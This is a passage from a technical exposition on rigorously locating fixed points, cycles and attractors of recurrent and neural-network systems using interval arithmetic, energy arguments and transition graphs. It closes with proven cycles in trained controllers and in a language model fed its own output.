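As before, tanh is bounded, so the search can be limited to a box in which |z_r| is at most the sum of the absolute values in column r of N. Branch-and-prune can therefore run in R dimensions instead of n. For rank 2, even a plain grid with 1,000 divisions per axis has only a million boxes, however many neurons the network has.

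This is an inference from the equation, and there seems to be no published attempt to do it on a trained network. The main difficulty would be that interval arithmetic overestimates the range of the sum, because every coordinate of z now appears in all n terms. If the rank is 1 and each of 100 neurons contributes a slope of +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the slopes largely cancel and typically sum to about 1 in absolute value, but the interval widths add up as if the slope were 10. The boxes would have to be about a tenth as wide in each direction, which for rank 2 means about 100 times as many. Linear bounds like those in α,β-CROWN would reduce the overestimation, because they add the slopes with their signs before computing an interval.

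The idea also applies to the Hopfield-type networks of Kubica and colleagues. For K stored patterns, the Hebb rule gives the weight matrix PPᵀ − K·I, where the columns of P are the patterns. Subtracting K·I removes the connections from each neuron to itself. This matrix usually has full rank, but at a fixed point each coordinate satisfies

2 artanh(x_i) + K x_i = (PPᵀx)_i

The left side increases with x_i, so it has an inverse function g. With z = Pᵀx, the equation becomes z = Pᵀg(Pz), which has only K unknowns. With three patterns, the search for their largest network would drop from 12 dimensions to three, and a network of 1,000 neurons would also need only three.

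Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network doesn't reduce in this way, because the random connections underneath its trained rank-3 matrix have full rank.

### Networks with only a few ReLU units

A designer can also keep the number of patterns small by making most units linear. In an almost-linear network only P units are ReLUs, so there are at most 2^P patterns, however large the state is.

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, trained such networks on chaotic systems and on two- and three-bit flip-flop memory tasks. They started with more ReLU units than necessary, then replaced some of them with linear units and retrained. Each replacement merges neighboring regions. Two regions that contain different fixed points must stay separate, because a region with a nonsingular system has at most one fixed point. Q isolated fixed points therefore need at least Q regions and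 at least log₂ Q ReLU units, rounded up. For one chaotic system with five fixed points, the minimum is three units.

Having enough regions doesn't guarantee that a suitable network exists. One ReLU unit makes two regions, but a single-unit network can't have an attractor in each, because an unstable fixed point must lie between two attractors on a line and would need a third region.

Tamura and Tanaka look for fixed points only in regions that a simulated trajectory has visited, so they would miss any fixed point elsewhere. Their larger networks for the first chaotic system had ten ReLU units, so testing all 1,024 activation patterns would have found any missed fixed points with little computation.

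### Continuous time

Step-by-step ReLU networks need data at regular intervals. Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a version for data at irregular times:

dx/dt = Ax + W max(x, 0) + b

where again only P of the units are ReLUs and the rest are linear. In each region the equation is linear, so its equilibrium is the solution of a single linear system, as before.

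The trajectory also has a formula within each region. Each coordinate is a constant plus a sum of exponentials in time. The formula holds until a ReLU unit changes sign, so the program needs the first time at which this happens. Most root-finding routines can't guarantee that. The function

e^(−2t) − 1.3e^(−t) + 0.4

is positive at t = 0 and at t = 2, but negative between about t = 0.22 and t = 0.69. A routine that looks for a change of sign between the endpoints would miss both crossings, and others might return the second one.

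Brändle and colleagues modeled their branch-and-prune root finder on the JuliaIntervals package. On the interval [0, 0.05], interval arithmetic shows that the function above stays greater than 0.004, so the program can discard that stretch. The first crossing it can't discard is the switching time. To prove something about the trajectory itself, the program would also need error bounds on the exponents and coefficients in the formula, which come from a numerical eigenvalue calculation.

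They trained networks on a simple model of a spiking neuron, on recordings from a real cortical neuron and on the chaotic Lorenz system. The network for the real neuron had both a stable equilibrium and a limit cycle, a closed loop that corresponds to spiking. They adapted SCYFI to find the equilibria, and they warn that their search can miss some if it is poorly initialized. A complete search would have avoided that risk by solving at most 4, 64 and 1,024 linear systems, because the three networks had only two, six and ten ReLU units.

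Limit cycles are harder. The user first guesses the sequence of regions the loop passes through. If the loop crosses borders r times in a d-dimensional state space, the unknowns are the r times between crossings and the d − 1 free coordinates of the starting point on a border. An equal number of equations require each crossing to happen on the right border and the loop to close. Brändle and colleagues solve them with an ordinary numerical method. A Krawczyk test on the same equations could in principle prove that the loop exists, but proving that no loop was missed would also require covering every other possible sequence of regions, and these can be arbitrarily long.

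## When a complete list of fixed points is not a complete list of attractors

A network can also settle into a cycle, which even a provably complete list of fixed points leaves out. The search with eleven boxes proved that the two-neuron network x₁ = tanh(2x₂), x₂ = tanh(2x₁) has exactly three fixed points. But when both neurons update simultaneously, the state (0.9575, −0.9575) moves to (−0.9575, 0.9575) and returns one step later.

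To find all such 2-cycles, we apply the map twice:

x₁ → tanh(2 tanh(2x₁)), x₂ → tanh(2 tanh(2x₂))

Each coordinate now depends only on its own earlier value, through the function φ from the first count of this network's fixed points. That function leaves exactly three numbers unchanged, 0 and ±0.9575, so the twofold map has 3 × 3 = 9 fixed points. Three of them are fixed points of the network itself. The other six form three 2-cycles:

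- (0.9575, −0.9575) and (−0.9575, 0.9575)
- (0.9575, 0) and (0, 0.9575)
- (−0.9575, 0) and (0, −0.9575)

The slope of φ is about 0.03 at ±0.9575 and 4 at 0. A small error in a nonzero coordinate therefore shrinks to zero, while a small error in a zero coordinate roughly quadruples every two steps. Only the first cycle is therefore stable. It attracts every state whose coordinates have opposite signs. These states fill half of the square [−1, 1]².

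A search for slow states would never find this cycle, because each step covers a distance of about 2.7, nearly the full diagonal of the square. The index test does not reveal it either, since the indices of the three fixed points already sum to 1.

### What symmetric weights rule out

In continuous time, the same weights produce no cycle. The weights are symmetric, meaning that neuron 1 influences neuron 2 exactly as strongly as neuron 2 influences neuron 1. Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, showed that such a network has an energy, a quantity that falls until the state stops moving. For the version dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x) + b, with r = tanh(x), the energy is

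E = −½ rᵀWr − bᵀr + Σ G(r_i)

where G(s) is the integral of artanh from 0 to s. Because W is symmetric, the derivative of E with respect to r_i is x_i − (Wr + b)_i, which is the velocity of x_i with its sign reversed. Since r_i changes 1 − r_i² times as fast as x_i,

dE/dt = −Σ (1 − r_i²)(dx_i/dt)²

The energy's rate of change is negative unless every velocity is zero. Cycles are therefore impossible, because a cycle would have to return to its starting energy, and chaos is impossible for a similar reason. If the fixed points are isolated, every trajectory settles at one of them. The same holds for dx/dt = −x + tanh(Wx + b), because the vector Wx + b then follows the equation that Hopfield studied.

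At r = (0.9575, −0.9575), the energy of the two-neuron network is about 3.01. It is 0 at the origin and about −0.65 at the two attractors. In continuous time, a state that starts at the first point moves to the origin, and even a tiny disturbance then sends it to an attractor. When both neurons update at once in discrete steps, the state alternates between two points, both with energy of about 3.01.

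A computer has to simulate the continuous version in steps, and these steps can bring the cycle back. Euler's method replaces x by x + h·dx/dt, where h is the step size. When h = 1, this is the simultaneous update. In this network, the 2-cycle exists when h is above 2/3 and is an attractor when h is above about 0.77. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) describes a similar artifact, an attracting 4-cycle caused by discretization.

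With simultaneous steps and symmetric weights, no cycle can be longer than two. *Convolutional Bipartite Attractor Networks* (2019) credits Koiran (1994) with conditions under which such a network always approaches a fixed point or a 2-cycle. One proof uses an energy that depends on two successive states, x and y:

L = −yᵀWx − bᵀ(x + y) + Σ [G(x_i) + G(y_i)]

If z is the state after y, the next step changes L by

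Σ [G(z_i) − G(x_i) − artanh(z_i)(z_i − x_i)]

The graph of G curves upward, so it lies above its tangent at z_i, and each term is negative unless x_i = z_i. L therefore keeps falling unless the state repeats every two steps. The proof requires symmetric weights, a constant input and an increasing, bounded activation function such as tanh.

If every eigenvalue of W is also above −1, the first energy, E, falls at every simultaneous step, which rules out 2-cycles too. The two-neuron network fails this condition because its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. Updating one neuron at a time removes its cycle. From (0.9575, −0.9575), updating the first neuron gives (−0.9575, −0.9575), which is a fixed point. *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics* proves corresponding results for neurons with only two values, though for those neurons one-at-a-time updates guarantee a fixed point only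 if no neuron is connected to itself.

The Hopfield-type networks of Kubica and colleagues have symmetric weights, so these results apply to them. With one stored pattern, the smallest eigenvalue is −0.5, and all attractors are fixed points. With three patterns, it is −1.5, and 2-cycles can occur. In the four-neuron network with three patterns, if the −1s come last, the state (0.8586, −0.8586, 0.8586, −0.8586) changes sign at every step, forming a stable 2-cycle. If the second and third patterns are neither equal nor opposite, the only fixed point is the origin, which is unstable, and the only attractor is a 2-cycle, so a complete list of that network's fixed points would contain no attractors.

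### Cycles up to a chosen length

Training rarely produces symmetric weights, and without them cycles can be longer. Changing the sign of one weight in the two-neuron network gives

x₁ → tanh(2x₂), x₂ → −tanh(2x₁)

The only fixed point is now the origin, which is unstable, and there are no 2-cycles. But the network has a stable 4-cycle, in which the state moves from (0.9575, 0.9575) to (0.9575, −0.9575), then (−0.9575, −0.9575), then (−0.9575, 0.9575), and back to the start. In continuous time, the same network's state spirals into the origin.

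The states of a k-cycle are fixed points of the k-fold map, which applies the network k times. Branch-and-prune can therefore list all cycles up to a chosen length K by searching for the fixed points of the k-fold map for every k up to K. Each k-cycle appears k times, once per state, and the search also finds shorter cycles whose length divides k. For a symmetric network, a search with k = 2 that leaves no undecided boxes finds every possible attractor.

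The search gets harder as k grows, because interval arithmetic encloses the result of every step in a new box. Suppose the weights rotate the state by 45 degrees. Near the origin, where tanh is almost linear, each step then turns a small square without changing its size, and the smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide. This growth, called the wrapping effect, makes the computed box about 1,000 times too wide after 20 steps. According to *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis*, the computed intervals can grow much faster than the true set of states even near a strongly attracting cycle.

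To prove that one particular cycle exists, the program can avoid this by treating all k states as unknowns and requiring each to be the update of the one before, so that every equation applies the network only once. The system then has kn unknowns, which is manageable for a single Krawczyk or radii-polynomial test but makes an exhaustive search much harder.

Without symmetry, there is generally no length K at which the search can safely stop. SCYFI found a 39-cycle in a network with only six state variables. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied a language model that receives its own output as input. Jones followed a 3-cycle as one setting changed and located nine successive doublings of its length, the last from 768 to 1,536. Beyond the point where such doublings accumulate, the motion can become chaotic, and a chaotic attractor is not a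 cycle of any length.

### A graph of possible transitions

Another method covers every kind of attractor at once. The program divides the state space into boxes, uses interval arithmetic to enclose where each box goes in one step, and draws an arrow from each box to every box that its enclosure touches. Gameiro, Gelb and Mischaikow call such a graph an outer approximation in *Rigorously Characterizing Dynamics with Machine Learning* (2025). It includes every arrow that a state follows, and possibly some that no state follows.

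A cyclic component is a largest possible group of boxes in which the arrows lead from every box to every other. A single box counts if it has an arrow to itself. A state that leaves a component can never return, and there are finitely many components, so every trajectory eventually stays in one of them. Fixed points, cycles and chaotic attractors must therefore lie in cyclic components, and the program can discard all boxes outside them, as *Extracting Global Dynamics of Loss Landscape in Deep Learning Models* (2021) explains.

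Nine boxes are enough for the original two-neuron network. We divide each axis into low ([−1, −0.5]), middle ([−0.5, 0.5]) and high ([0.5, 1]). If a neuron's input is high, its next value lies between tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 and tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, which is also high. A low input gives a low value, and a middle input can give a low, middle or high value.

| Box (x₁, x₂) | Possible next boxes |
| --- | --- |
| (high, high) | (high, high) |
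| (low, low) | (low, low) |
| (high, low) | (low, high) |
| (low, high) | (high, low) |
| (high, middle) | (low, high), (middle, high), (high, high) |
| (middle, high) | (high, low), (high, middle), (high, high) |
| (low, middle) | (low, low), (middle, low), (high, low) |
| (middle, low) | (low, low), (low, middle), (low, high) |
| (middle, middle) | all nine |

The graph has six cyclic components, one for each of the three fixed points and three 2-cycles. Each of the boxes (high, high), (low, low) and (middle, middle) is a component by itself, and the other six boxes form three pairs.

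In the four boxes with no middle coordinate, the slope of tanh(2x) is at most 0.84, so the map brings any two states in the same box closer together. These boxes therefore contain exactly two attracting fixed points and one attracting 2-cycle. In the other five, a nonzero middle value grows by at least half at every step as it passes from one neuron to the other, so it soon leaves the middle range. Only states with a coordinate of exactly zero can stay in these five boxes, and they are unstable, so the network has exactly three attractors.

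The result depends on the grid. If we cut each axis only at 0, the origin is a corner of all four boxes, every box has an arrow to every other, and we can prove nothing from the graph. A component can also be spurious. For example, a box near a slow point has an arrow to itself if it is too wide, even if it contains no fixed point. Narrower boxes remove the arrow.

Gameiro and colleagues use the Conley index, a topological quantity computed from the graph, to prove that some components contain states that stay in them forever. The proof works when the index is nontrivial. A component with a trivial index may or may not contain such states. They also explain why the graph is a more realistic goal than an exact description of the dynamics. Near a bifurcation, an arbitrarily small error in the map can change the number of fixed points, but a region that the map sends strictly into its own interior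 keeps this property if the error is small enough.

Dimension is the main limit, as in other exhaustive searches. The program can reduce the work by starting with a coarse grid and splitting only the boxes in cyclic components. If the weight matrix has low rank R, the grid needs only R dimensions, as in the search for fixed points.

Published graphs for trained systems are not always rigorous. *V-MORALS* (2026) applies a trained network to the corners of each box, but points inside the box may map elsewhere. For example, x² sends both ends of [−1, 1] to 1 and the middle to 0. *Morse Graphs* (2022), which studies robot controllers, widens the computed images using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the map can stretch distances. This gives a valid outer approximation if the constant is a true upper bound.

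*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) avoids a full grid by computing a sequence of nested boxes that provably shrink toward an attracting set. It demonstrates the method on an eight-dimensional system with a neural-network controller. Every trajectory that starts in the outer box approaches the inner set, but the proof doesn't cover trajectories that start outside that box.

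### Cycles proved in trained systems

A controller without memory still forms a loop with the machine it controls, because it takes in the machine's state and outputs a force, and a simulator then computes the next state. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for bad cycles in two such loops, one where the controller should balance a pendulum upright and one where it should swing up a pole on a moving cart and keep it upright.

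They trained deep networks by reinforcement learning, then approximated them with small networks and short formulas. For each controller, an evolutionary search looked for starting states from which the system performed badly for a long time. Newton's method then adjusted part of the trajectory to form a closed cycle. To prove that the cycle exists, the program treated all the cycle's states as unknowns and ran a contraction test much like the radii-polynomial test. For one published formula, the longest proven pendulum cycle listed has 1,870 steps with two numbers each, so the test handled 3,740 unknowns.

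The test requires a differentiable map, but ReLU units and limits on force and speed create kinks where the map has no derivative. The program therefore stops with an error if an interval touches a kink. When the proof failed at a fixed time step, Cyranka and colleagues treated the time step as another unknown. A successful proof then applies to a step size close to the intended one.

The published formula balanced the pendulum from all 100 plotted starting angles in the simulator used for training. In a second simulator that computes each step differently, its average score fell from −150 to −703 (higher is better). Cyranka and colleagues proved that the second simulator has a 28-step cycle in which the pendulum repeatedly goes over the top. Some formulas they derived themselves have such cycles even in the training simulator.

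The deep network was more robust on the pendulum. It scored −149 and −138 in the two simulators, and the search found no stable cycle. For the cart and pole, the researchers proved that cycles exist for a deep network with layers of 400 and 300 units, using a time step within 2% of the one used in training. In these mild failures, the pole oscillates slightly instead of staying perfectly still. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a deep-network controller.

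The wrapping effect made long simulations much harder to verify than cycles. A rigorous simulation of one 1,000-step pendulum trajectory needed 163-bit numbers. For the deep cart-and-pole controller, the intervals grew too wide to bound the score of a long run. The cycle proofs still worked because each equation in them covers only one step.

These proofs establish that particular cycles exist but don't rule out others. For the pendulum, a transition graph could in principle show whether there are others. The pendulum's state has only two coordinates, an angle and a speed between −8 and 8, so dividing each into 1,000 intervals would give a grid of a million boxes.

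Jones used interval arithmetic to prove that cycles exist in a much larger system, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with its output fed back as input. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loop averages the vectors that represent the tokens, weighted by these probabilities, and places the result after a fixed prompt as the next input. The state is a vector of 896 numbers. Jones proved that an attracting 8-cycle exists at one setting and that an attracting 2-cycle and 3-cycle coexist at another.

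An energy argument shows that these cycles depend on the transformer. If the input vector went straight to the output layer, the derivative of the map would be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and an energy would fall at every step, as in the tanh networks with eigenvalues above −1. With the transformer in place, Jones could rule out cycles only at high temperatures, where the probabilities are more even and the map is a contraction. The proof requires a temperature of at least 2,700, while the highest temperature at which the model was chaotic without other adjustments was about 1.9.

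A grid in 896 dimensions is infeasible, so Jones searched for other attractors by simulation. Jones scanned the same range of settings eight times, with different starting states, and found two families of attractors. Both were present at 9,675 of 49,152 settings, where a scan from a single start would have shown only one. A slow approach to a cycle can also look like chaos in a simulation. Of 384 settings that looked chaotic after 600 steps, 65 eventually reached a cycle, the slowest after 97,500 steps.
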